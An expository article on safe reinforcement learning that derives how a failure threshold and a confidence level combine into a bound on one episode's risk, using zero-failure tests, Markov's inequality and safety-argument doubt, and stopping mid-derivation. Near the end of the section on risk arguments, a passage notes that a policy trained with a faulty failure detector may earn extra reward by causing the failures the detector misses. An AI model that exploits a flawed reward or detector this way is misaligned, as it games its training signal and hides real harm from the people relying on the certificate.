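# How a confidence level and a failure threshold combine into the risk of a single episode

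## What does a safety guarantee with two probabilities promise?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and penalties how to act over a sequence of steps. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that some specified harm stay rare. No method can be certain from finite data that it has met this requirement, so several methods attach two small probabilities to their output. A typical certificate states with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 1% of its runs. The 1% is a limit on the failure rate in future runs, while the remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the data behind the certificate were misleading.

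Someone about to run the system once usually wants to know the chance that this run will end badly. The certificate does not state that chance. It does imply an upper bound of ε + δ − εδ, where ε is the 1% and δ is the 5%, but only under one meaning of "chance".

### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run of a policy, and its length depends on the application. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats one user's whole history of visits to a website as an episode. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an episode is one day for a simulated diabetes patient, and the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. When a certificate refers to failure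 in 1% of episodes, that means three or four bad days a year if an episode is a day, or one patient in a hundred if it is a whole course of treatment.

A cost is a number that measures the harm done in an episode. The simplest is the indicator cost C, which is 1 if the episode contains the catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If the catastrophe has probability p, the expected cost is

E[C] = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

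The expectation of an indicator cost is a probability, so a limit on the average cost also limits how often the catastrophe happens. (This isn't true of costs that can take other values.) The failure rate V of a policy is this expectation under that policy, which is the probability that a single episode fails.

The expected cost equals the failure rate only when the discount factor γ, which shrinks later costs, is 1. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) assign a cost of 1 to the step at which the system violates a safety requirement, end the episode there, and add up the discounted costs. They accurately describe the result as a failure probability discounted over time. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 contributes only 0.99^200, or about 0.13. A limit of 1% on the expected discounted cost would then allow a policy to fail in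 more than 7% of episodes if every failure came at step 200 or later.

### The form of the guarantee

Let D be the data that a method receives and π(D) the policy it returns. The two-level guarantee is

P( V(π(D)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is taken over the draw of D. The inner probability, inside V, is taken over the episodes of the policy once it is fixed. The threshold ε is the highest failure rate the guarantee allows, and the doubt δ is the highest probability it allows of the method returning a policy whose failure rate exceeds ε.

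High-confidence policy improvement has this form. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, presented an algorithm whose user picks any lower bound on performance and any δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy performing below the bound is then at most δ. To turn this into a safety guarantee, give each safe episode a reward of 1 and each failed one a reward of 0. Expected performance is then 1 − V, and a performance bound of 1 − ε is the same as a threshold of ε. (The paper gives the name "confidence level" to δ itself; the more usual convention reserves it for 1 − δ.)

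Thomas and colleagues later generalised the idea. They define an algorithm *a* as "Seldonian" if Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a(D) is the algorithm's output, and g is a user-supplied measure of undesirable behaviour. Setting g = V − ε gives the two-level guarantee. Their reinforcement learning algorithm instead compares the new policy with the old one. With an indicator cost, g becomes V(new) − V(old), so the old policy's failure rate replaces ε. The user learns that the new policy probably fails no more often than the old one, but not how often it fails.

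All these methods need a fallback for when the data are insufficient. Thomas and colleagues have the algorithm return "No Solution Found", after which the user goes back to whatever was in place before. (They print the condition for this output as g > 0, which would count it as a violation, but their argument holds only if g ≤ 0.) The algorithm in Berducci and Grosu returns the old policy if no candidate passes. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a driving policy, replacing it only when a high-confidence lower bound for the candidate exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The rule does not account for the error in that estimate.

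Allowing an algorithm to refuse makes the guarantee possible, but also very easy to satisfy. Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. A certificate with a fixed ε also doesn't cover the fallback. If the method refuses and the operator runs the old system, that system can have any failure rate.

### A test with 299 episodes

Suppose a team has trained a policy and wants a certificate with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The team uses a zero-failure test: it runs the policy for n fresh, independent episodes and certifies it only if none of them fails.

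A policy with failure rate v gets through one episode safely with probability 1 − v, and through n of them with probability (1 − v)^n. This falls as v rises. Among the policies that deserve to be rejected, those just above the threshold therefore have the best chance of slipping through, and that chance is below (1 − ε)^n. The team needs

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

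With 298 episodes, a policy at the threshold passes with probability 0.05004, just over the 0.05 limit. With 299, the probability is 0.0495, so 299 is the smallest number of episodes that meets the limit.

The argument holds however the team trained the policy, as long as the 299 episodes played no part in choosing it. If the team had tested 1,000 candidates, each with a failure rate just over 1%, about 50 would have passed by luck, so a pass would not show that the chosen policy's failure rate was 1% or less. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data in two, using one part to select a single candidate and the other only to test it.

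Repeated testing weakens the guarantee in a similar way. A team that retrains and retests after each failure gives bad candidates more chances to pass. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) states that the error probability over k iterations is at most min{1, kδ}, correcting the 2015 paper, which had printed 2δ in place of kδ. For ten tests at δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.5. If each test used new, independent data, the bound would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, but Thomas left open whether that smaller bound holds when the iterations share training data. The stated δ covers only one run of the method, so anyone who runs it repeatedly has to account for the repetitions.

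The method in *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) works much like the running example. It trains controllers for simulated robots, then samples random scenarios in search of a violation. If it finds none, it certifies the controller with ε = δ = 0.01. Otherwise it uses the violations for further training, and it may end without a solution. A plain zero-failure test of one fixed candidate at those settings would need 459 clean episodes, while the paper reports well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios.

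They also ran the verification step on 25 published controllers for four standard simulated robots, checking only safety, and 19 failed. Although passing the test supports a claim that V is low, failing it shows only that V is not zero. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would still fail a 459-episode test 37% of the time.

Many other methods replace the exact count with an approximate bound on the average cost. They usually use Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, or the bootstrap, which estimates the spread of the average by resampling the data. Theocharous and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe" because their true error rate can exceed δ. Both methods worked well in their simulation, which put 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached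 it, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout.

Putting an upper bound on a rare catastrophe is much harder. If no episode in the sample fails, the average cost and the standard deviation are both 0, so the t-test formula gives an upper bound of exactly 0. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 episodes without a failure, and the formula would then certify it as perfect. For rare failures, the zero-failure test is a safer model of what a certificate can mean.

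### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A particular policy has a fixed failure rate, though nobody knows its value. Thomas and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to give such a policy a 95% probability of being safe, meaning that its failure rate is below the threshold. On this frequentist view, in which probabilities are long-run frequencies, the probability is 1 or 0 because the rate either is below the threshold or isn't. Testing tells people more about the failure rate but doesn't change it.

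The doubt δ describes the algorithm. Berducci and Grosu explicitly treat safety as a property of the algorithm, while much other work treats it as a property of the trained policy. Checking this directly means running the whole algorithm many times, which is practical only in simulation. Thomas and colleagues did so in their diabetes study, and in 200 trials their algorithm never returned a treatment policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common.

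The marginal failure probability is the chance that an episode fails, averaged over both the draw of the data and the episode itself. If a great many teams each collected their own data, trained a policy, tested it and, if it passed, ran one further episode, the marginal failure probability would be the fraction of all the teams whose further episode failed. If the method doesn't certify a team's policy, that team runs no further episode and counts as not having failed.

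Suppose training produces a good policy (V = 0.001) 80% of the time and a bad one (V = 0.02) the other 20%. Of 100,000 teams using the 299-episode test, 80,000 have a good policy, and about 59,300 of those pass. Of the 20,000 with a bad policy, about 48 pass. Among the policies that pass, about 59 good ones and one bad one fail in the next episode, so the marginal failure probability is about 60 in 100,000, or 0.0006. Each team's policy fails at a rate of either 0.001 or 0.02, not 0.0006. The frequency of false certificates, meaning runs that return a policy with V above ε, is about 48 in 100,000, far below the permitted 5%.

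If training goes wrong every time, all 100,000 teams have a policy with V = 0.02. About 238 pass, and all their certificates are false. The guarantee still holds, since 238 in 100,000 is well under 5%. The marginal failure probability is only around 0.00005 because nearly all the teams ran nothing, yet each certified policy fails on average in one episode out of fifty. The doubt limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all runs, but not the share of issued certificates that are false. The marginal failure probability doesn't measure the risk of a certified policy either.

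The same distinction appears in work on prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) reviews methods that use calibration data to control a model's errors. Some give a marginal guarantee, which keeps the expected loss below a limit on average over the calibration data and the new case together. Others give a two-level guarantee, which keeps the expected loss on new cases below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. Simeone and Romano suggest that the two-level guarantee may be more relevant in practice. A user has only one calibration set, and good results with other sets don't help if that one is bad.

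A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior belief about V, updates it on the test results, and takes the average of V under the updated belief as the probability that the next episode fails. This probability applies to the particular policy being assessed, but it depends on the prior, which the two-level guarantee does not supply.

### Markov's inequality

An average can also yield a two-level statement, through a result named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. If a random quantity X is never negative and has mean m, then for any a > 0

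P(X ≥ a) ≤ m / a.

X is at least a with probability P(X ≥ a) and at least 0 otherwise, so its mean m is at least a · P(X ≥ a). Dividing by a gives P(X ≥ a) ≤ m/a.

Here X is the failure rate V, which varies from one run of the procedure to the next and counts as 0 when the procedure refuses to return a policy. If the marginal failure probability is 0.001, the mean of V is also 0.001, so at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 10% of runs can return a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because the mean would be exactly 0.001 if one run in ten returned a policy with V = 0.01 and the others returned policies that never failed. Reaching the running example's δ = 0.05 at ε = 0.01 this way would require a marginal failure probability of at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

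## How do the two numbers combine into a bound on one episode?

Markov's inequality turns an average failure probability into a two-level guarantee. Bounding the risk of a single episode requires the opposite step, from the two-level guarantee to an average. Suppose for now that the method always returns a policy, and let F be the event that the next episode fails.

### The derivation

Given the data D, the method returns one particular policy, and the next episode fails with probability V. Averaging over the possible data gives the marginal failure probability:

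P(F) = E[ P(F | D) ] = E[V].

This is the law of total expectation, which lets us average within each case first and then across the cases. If half of all data sets led to a policy with V = 0.002 and half to one with V = 0.01, P(F) would be 0.006.

In practice nobody knows how V is distributed. The guarantee supplies only one fact about it, that V rarely exceeds ε, so the mean has to be split at that point. Let q = P(V > ε) be the probability of a false certificate. Then

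E[V] = q · E[V | V > ε] + (1 − q) · E[V | V ≤ ε].

If the certificate is false, the guarantee sets no limit on V, but V is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If the certificate is true, V is at most ε. Therefore

P(F) ≤ q · 1 + (1 − q) · ε = ε + (1 − ε)q.

The guarantee doesn't give the value of q, only that q ≤ δ. Putting δ in its place needs a justification, because the term (1 − q)ε shrinks as q grows. In the form on the right, q appears once, multiplied by 1 − ε, which is never negative. The whole expression therefore rises with q, and its largest permitted value is at q = δ:

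P(F) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)δ = ε + δ − εδ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the combined bound is 0.0595. In terms of 100,000 teams, at most 5,000 get a false certificate, and the derivation allows all of those to fail. The other 95,000 fail at a rate of at most 1%, which adds 950. The total is 5,950. (The premises do permit a case this bad, though it takes a very peculiar method to produce it.)

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, reaches the same figure by bounding the probability of success. The setting there is prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that fail when the true answer lies outside them. In the terms used here, Markov's inequality applied to 1 − V gives

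1 − P(F) = E[1 − V] ≥ (1 − ε) · P(V ≤ ε) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − δ),

and 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ) is the combined bound. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had already derived the same expression for an expert's doubts about safety-critical software.

The product (1 − ε)(1 − δ) comes from multiplying the probability that the certificate is true by the probability of a safe episode given a true certificate. This doesn't require the two events to be independent, because the second probability is conditional on the first event.

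### Where the premises enter

The indicator cost makes the expected cost of an episode equal to the failure probability V, and caps it at 1 when the certificate is false. A cost that could reach 50 would not be capped at 1. Hulsman also points out that for other measures of risk, ε need not be a probability, since its size depends on the scale of the measure. Adding δ, a probability, to a threshold measured in dollars or injuries would mix units.

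The last line of the derivation replaces q with δ, so it requires a valid δ. If a method states a δ of 5% but its true rate of false certificates is 8%, the bound for ε = 0.01 rises from 0.0595 to 0.0892. Repeated testing raises it further. For ten tests, the error probability is up to 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.505.

Thomas and colleagues observe that inequalities that hold for any distribution, such as Hoeffding's, can require an impractical amount of data. In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality would need 14,979 episodes without a failure, while the zero-failure test would need 299. Thomas and colleagues accept approximate bounds as a substitute, although δ may then be invalid, and they ask designers to state the assumptions behind those bounds.

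The equation P(F | D) = V assumes that, once the policy is fixed, the next episode is independent of the data and comes from the distribution that defines V. A change in the conditions of use breaks the second assumption. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which calibrates planning for damaged robots, states that its guarantee does not cover a new distribution of missions or robots damaged in ways outside the population that supplied the data. For such a robot, V describes a different distribution of episodes, no matter how large the test was.

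### When the method declines

If the method can refuse to return a policy, δ limits the joint probability that it returns one and that the policy's failure rate is above ε. A refusal cannot add to that probability.

Let r be the probability that the method returns a policy, and let q now be the probability that it returns one with V > ε. It returns a policy with V ≤ ε with probability r − q, so

P(policy returned and F) ≤ q + ε(r − q) = εr + (1 − ε)q ≤ εr + (1 − ε)δ.

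Since r is at most 1, this never exceeds the combined bound. If the method returns a policy half the time, the running example gives 0.005 + 0.0495 = 0.0545.

This counts a refusal as an episode that didn't fail, which is right only if the operator then runs nothing or something perfectly safe. More often the operator runs a fallback policy. If its failure rate is f, it adds f(1 − r) to the total. For f ≤ ε the addition is at most ε(1 − r), and the sum comes back to

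εr + ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)δ = ε + δ − εδ.

The combined bound therefore covers the whole arrangement, including the fallback, as long as the fallback also meets the threshold. If the old system fails in 4% of episodes and runs half the time, the bound in the running example rises to 0.0745.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which concerns classifiers, uses a convention that fits this result. It sets g, the measure of undesirable behaviour, to 0 for "No Solution Found", so that a refusal always satisfies the constraint g ≤ 0. With g = V − ε, this treats a refusal as a policy that fails at exactly the threshold rate.

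Conditioning on a returned policy means dividing the bound by r. If the method returns a policy in one run out of five, r is 0.2 and the bound in the running example rises from 0.0515 to 0.2575.

A low rate of false certificates is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. For its experiments, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline and the probability of returning one strictly better. An algorithm that always refuses would score zero on both. More data can make refusals rarer. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* proves that its algorithm's probability of returning a fair solution approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that a nontrivial fair solution exists.

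### The larger number governs

Exchanging ε and δ leaves the combined bound unchanged. A certificate with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 allows 1,000 false certificates per 100,000 teams and 4,950 failures among the rest, which again totals 5,950. The bound on a single episode is the same whether the 5% is the failure rate of an acceptable policy or the chance of having received an unacceptable one.

The bound is never below the larger of the two numbers and never above twice that number. Improving the smaller one therefore achieves little. If the team lowers ε from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps δ at 0.05, the bound becomes

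0.001 + 0.05 − 0.00005 = 0.05095.

This 90% cut in the permitted failure rate lowers the bound on one episode by only about 14%. Even ε = 0 would leave the bound at 0.05, because there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the certificate is false, and the guarantee doesn't limit how badly the policy behaves in that case.

The guarantee's limit on the risk of one episode is higher than ε, the number in the certificate that looks like a failure rate, so quoting ε alone understates the limit. The limit is almost six times ε in the running example, and about 51 times ε when ε = 0.001. The true risk may well be below ε, but the two-level guarantee alone doesn't show that. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a Seldonian constraint that the probability of causing harm be at most 5%. If δ is also 5%, the limit for one episode is 9.75%.

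### What the combined figure leaves out

The combined bound limits an average over data sets, so the rate for a single data set can exceed it without contradicting the guarantee. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* had a marginal target of 5%, but observed rates for individual splits of the calibration data went as high as 5.8%.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) quantifies the variation for a standard method. In its example, a robot's performance in K calibration runs sets a limit for its next run. The probability that the next run stays within the limit depends on those K runs. For continuous measurements, this probability follows a beta distribution centred around the target, and the distribution narrows as K increases. At a target failure rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration runs and 0.7 with 999.

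A two-level guarantee limits how often such variation takes V above ε, and combining the two numbers into one loses that information. Markov's inequality can't recover it, because an average of 0.0595 gives only P(V ≥ 0.01) ≤ 5.95, which is no restriction. It therefore makes sense to report ε and δ next to the combined figure.

Prinster and colleagues argue that neither kind of guarantee is strictly better than the other, because limits on the average are less conservative. Their method sets such a limit directly. An operator who needs only a limit on the average may do better with a method like theirs than with a two-level guarantee that must then be converted.

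### The simple sum

One way to combine the two numbers is to add them. The justification is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses this rule to prove that two statements, one failing with probability at most β and the other with probability at most δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

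In the running example the sum is 0.06, or 6,000 teams in 100,000 instead of 5,950. The extra 50 come from applying the 1% failure rate to all 100,000 teams, including the 5,000 with false certificates, which were all already counted as failures.

The lemma in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* can't subtract this overlap, because it allows both statements to depend on both sources of randomness. The two failures could then never coincide, and the sum would be exact. The overlap can be subtracted for a two-level guarantee because the data alone determine whether the certificate is false, and the threshold ε applies separately to every data set that yields a true certificate.

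| ε | δ | ε + δ | ε + δ − εδ | Excess of the sum over the combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.05095 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0595 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 17.6% |

The sum ε + δ overstates the combined bound by a fraction no larger than the smaller of ε and δ. For the values in a typical safety certificate, the sum is a good approximation. Bloomfield and colleagues drop the product εδ in an example where it is about 0.00000009 and the target is 0.001. The product matters when both numbers are large, as they may be in an early test with little data. At ε = δ = 0.6, the sum is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, while the combined bound is 0.84.

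## When is the combined bound exact?

The combined bound is calculated as if every falsely certified policy always fails and every other policy fails at exactly the threshold rate. Few real methods behave like that, but no derivation from the two-level guarantee can give a smaller bound, because a method can satisfy the guarantee and still fail exactly as often as the bound allows.

### The worst case

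Suppose V takes only two values. It equals ε with probability 1 − δ, and it equals 1 with probability δ. Then V ≤ ε with probability exactly 1 − δ, so the guarantee holds, and the marginal failure probability is

E[V] = (1 − δ) · ε + δ · 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

Bloomfield and colleagues reach this distribution by starting from any distribution that puts probability 1 − δ at or below ε, then moving all of that probability up to ε and the rest up to 1. Their distribution describes an expert's beliefs about one system, whereas here it describes how V varies from one data set to another, but the arithmetic is identical.

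### A method that ignores its data

A method that produces this distribution is easy to write down. A robot next to a staircase can either stand still, which is always safe, or drive over the edge, which is always a catastrophe. A policy may choose between these actions at random, and one that drives over the edge in 1% of episodes has V = 0.01.

The method ignores its data and rolls a twenty-sided die. On a 1, it returns the policy that always drives over the edge. On any other number, it returns the policy that does so 1% of the time. This satisfies the two-level guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, provided the outer probability covers the die as well as the data. The next episode fails with probability 0.0595.

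Nobody would deploy the die-rolling method, but someone who knows only ε and δ can't tell it from a good one. Any smaller bound computed from those two numbers alone would be wrong for it. A smaller bound requires more information, such as how the method tests its policies or how badly a bad policy can behave.

Bloomfield and colleagues briefly consider assuming a limit on how high the failure rate could be. An expert might be sure that the true rate is at most 100 times the stated one. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, V could then never exceed 0.01, and the bound would fall from about 0.05 to about 0.0006. They warn that such assumptions are "harder to defend" than the worst case. In the running example, this assumption would not lower the bound, because 100 times 1% is already 100%.

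### What equality requires

Let q again be the probability of a false certificate. The gap between the combined bound and the marginal failure probability has three parts:

(ε + δ − εδ) − E[V] = (1 − ε)(δ − q) + q · E[1 − V | V > ε] + (1 − q) · E[ε − V | V ≤ ε].

None of them can be negative, so the bound is exact only when all three are zero. This requires that

- false certificates occur exactly as often as the guarantee allows, so that q = δ;
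- every policy with a false certificate fails in every episode;
- every other policy has a failure rate of exactly ε.

A method that trains for reward may well use up most of its safety allowance if faster driving earns more reward, but its failure probability would equal ε for every data set only by coincidence. This hardly matters when ε is much smaller than δ, because most of the bound then comes from δ. Bloomfield and colleagues give an extreme case in which an expert is 99.9% confident that a system is perfect and, in the worst case, an imperfect system is certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next use is then 0.001, all of it from the expert's doubt that the system is perfect.

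The conditions on false certificates are hard to satisfy together if the test works. In the 299-episode test, the rate of false certificates comes close to 5% only if training keeps producing policies with V just above 1%, and those policies are far from certain to fail. A policy that always fails would fail its first test episode and never receive a certificate. The risk can therefore come near the combined bound only if something lets a terrible policy pass as easily as a good one.

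### Defects that the test cannot reveal

A faulty failure detector can do this. Suppose the detector in a driving simulator registers collisions with cars but not with pedestrians. A policy that hits a pedestrian in every episode, but never a car, passes all 299 episodes. Any policy whose only failures are collisions with pedestrians passes with probability 1 whatever the value of V, so a pass gives no information about V.

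The more failures a detector misses, the weaker the certificate. If it catches each failure independently with probability c, a policy with failure rate v passes n episodes with probability (1 − cv)^n. The certificate then limits cV, the rate of detected failures. With c = 0.5, a certificate for 1% supports a limit of only 2% on V. With c = 0.01, it supports no limit, because a policy that fails every time still passes 299 episodes with probability 0.0495.

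A simulator without the hazard has the same effect. If the real roads have ice and the simulated ones don't, the test measures a failure rate that excludes every accident on ice. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives representative testing as an example of an assumption behind a statistical safety claim.

A misstated specification can undermine several checks at once. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) study a claim supported by both testing and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The tests need an oracle, which decides whether a run counts as a failure. Littlewood and Wright expect an assessor who doubts the specification to doubt the oracle more as well. If the specification and the oracle contain the same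 mistake, the proof and the tests can both succeed even though the system is unsafe.

### Adding this doubt to δ

The δ of the 299-episode test covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The calculation assumes that the detector, the simulator and the specification are right, so any doubt about them must be added to δ.

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through a case in which a system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the assumptions hold, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Now suppose the assessor is only 99% sure of the assumptions and, to be cautious, counts the claim as false whenever they are false. The doubt about the claim becomes

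0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199,

which is about twice the statistical doubt.

Let a be the probability that some assumption is false. The total doubt is then a + (1 − a)δ, which replaces δ in the combined bound. With a = 0.02, the total doubt in the running example is 0.069, and the bound rises from 0.0595 to 0.0783. A run of 688 clean episodes would reduce δ to 0.001 and the bound to 0.0308, but no number of episodes could bring the bound below 0.0298, because more testing under the same assumptions doesn't reduce a. For example, further runs in a simulator without ice don't reduce the doubt about ice.

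The doubt δ is a frequency, whereas *a* can only be a degree of belief, because a given simulator either contains the hazard or doesn't. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat both as degrees of belief, which makes it legitimate to add them but means that two assessors can arrive at different totals. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a new method for assessing the confidence that a safety argument provides.

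Reducing *a* requires a different kind of evidence, and repeating the same check may not be enough. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, that exploded during a test in 2007 because of a simple error in the balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the error. In one example modelled by Littlewood and Wright, adding a different type of argument cut the doubt to a third. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second argument lowered the overall confidence, though they leave open whether this happens with real experts and real systems.

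### When the risk argument itself may be wrong

For catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, doubt about the argument can swamp the number that it yields. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report estimates P(X | A), while a decision depends on

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

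where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flaw would leave one chance in a thousand of catastrophe, the second term is one in a million. The overall risk is then a thousand times the reported one.

This formula becomes the combined bound when P(X | A) = ε, P(¬A) = δ and P(X | ¬A) = 1. In the example, the bound would be about one in a thousand, a thousand times Ord and colleagues' estimate.

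"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error, as does a simulator that leaves out the hazard. The bomb's designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues rely on indirect evidence for how often flaws occur. They cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. These figures make it hard to believe that any argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw. But they are a poor guide to a particular safety report, because most of the statistical errors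 were slips in rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion.

### The particle-collider case

Their main case is the LHC, which critics feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Johnson recounts how the argument for its safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists gave assurances that no collider could make black holes in the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make them under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report then relied on the prediction that any such black hole would evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

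A new analysis in 2008 gave three arguments that black holes would not be dangerous. First, they should decay. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to do. If they can shed it, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars rule out rapid growth. Ord and colleagues agree that the combination is much stronger than any single argument, since each covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

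The 2008 analysis gave no probability of disaster, so "Probing the Improbable" works backwards from an acceptable loss. If 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) could be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no argument for a figure that low and calls for further analysis.

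The calculation that Ord and colleagues published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010 supports only the conclusion that the safety analysis had not shown the LHC's risk to be acceptable. When the article came out, the Oxford Martin School, a research institute, made a stronger claim in its summary, stating that they had found the risks to be larger than the official estimates.

### Replies

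A flawed argument for safety does not make disaster certain. Johnson accepts this for the LHC, but adds that the upper bound on the risk still consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. The RHIC, an earlier collider near New York, had run for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety argument had ignored a selection effect. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

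Scott Alexander's 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* proposes that, if an argument is flawed, the missing term should be the probability that seemed right before hearing it. An argument with a 1% chance of being unsound can therefore lower the probability of a disaster by a factor of about 100 at most, however small the number it produces. Not every small probability needs correcting. A given person's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players was one in a billion to begin with, and a misunderstanding of the lottery is as likely to count against that person as in their favour.

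Ord and colleagues argue that an error is more likely to have made a tiny reported risk too low than too high, because almost any other value is larger. The correction matters much less for ordinary certificates than for those that report tiny risks. An extra doubt of one in a thousand raises the bound in the running example only from 0.0595 to 0.0604. With ε and δ both at one in a million, the same doubt raises it about 500-fold, from 0.000002 to 0.001.

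Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. No argument can completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil destroys the world, but they say that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

For a certified policy, Alexander's rule means returning to the failure rate the assessor expected before the test. If earlier policies of the same type failed in 10% of episodes, then at a = 0.02, false assumptions would contribute 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 instead of 0.02, lowering the figure for the running example from 0.0783 to 0.0603. This supposes that the new policy is no worse than its predecessors when the assumptions are false, which may be too generous in reinforcement learning. If the same faulty detector also supplied the penalties during training, the policy was not penalized for the failures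 the detector missed, and may even have earned extra reward by causing them.

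## Why is the combined bound usually much too high?

The combined bound is calculated as if every policy with a failure rate V above ε failed in every episode, but the test behind a certificate usually rules that out. Even a policy that fails half the time has only about one chance in 10⁹⁰ of completing 299 episodes safely.

### The area under a curve

For any t between 0 and 1, let P(V > t) be the probability that the method returns a policy with a failure rate above t. The mean of V is the area under this curve:

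E[V] = ∫₀¹ P(V > t) dt.

If V is 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the curve has height 0.5 up to t = 0.2 and height 0 after that. The area under it is 0.1, which is also the average of V.

The two-level guarantee fixes one point of the curve, P(V > ε) ≤ δ. The curve never rises, so its height is at most δ everywhere to the right of ε. To the left of ε it can be as high as 1. The largest possible area is therefore

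ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · δ,

which is the combined bound. In the running example, 0.01 of the area lies to the left of ε and 0.0495 to the right.

The 299-episode test limits the curve at every other point too. If V counts as 0 when the test refuses a policy, then P(V > t) ≤ (1 − t)^299 for every t. At t = 0.05 the limit is about two in ten million. Adding just this one point to the original one lowers the bound from 0.0595 to

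0.01 + 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0000002 ≈ 0.012.

If we use every point, we get ∫₀¹ (1 − t)^299 dt = 1/300, or about 0.0033. The area to the right of ε contributes only 0.00016 of this, compared with 0.0495 in the combined bound.

The area under the whole curve can give a useful bound even when a single point on the curve does not. Suppose a team fixes 1,000 candidate policies, gives each a 299-episode test and returns one that passes. By the union bound, P(V > t) is at most 1,000 × (1 − t)^299 or 1, whichever is smaller. At t = 0.01 this limit is 1, so the combined bound is also 1, but the area under the whole curve is only about 0.026. This calculation requires the team to fix all the candidates before testing and to count every one.

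### A fixed policy

For a single policy, the zero-failure test allows even less than 1/300. A policy with failure rate p passes and then fails its next episode with probability

p(1 − p)^299.

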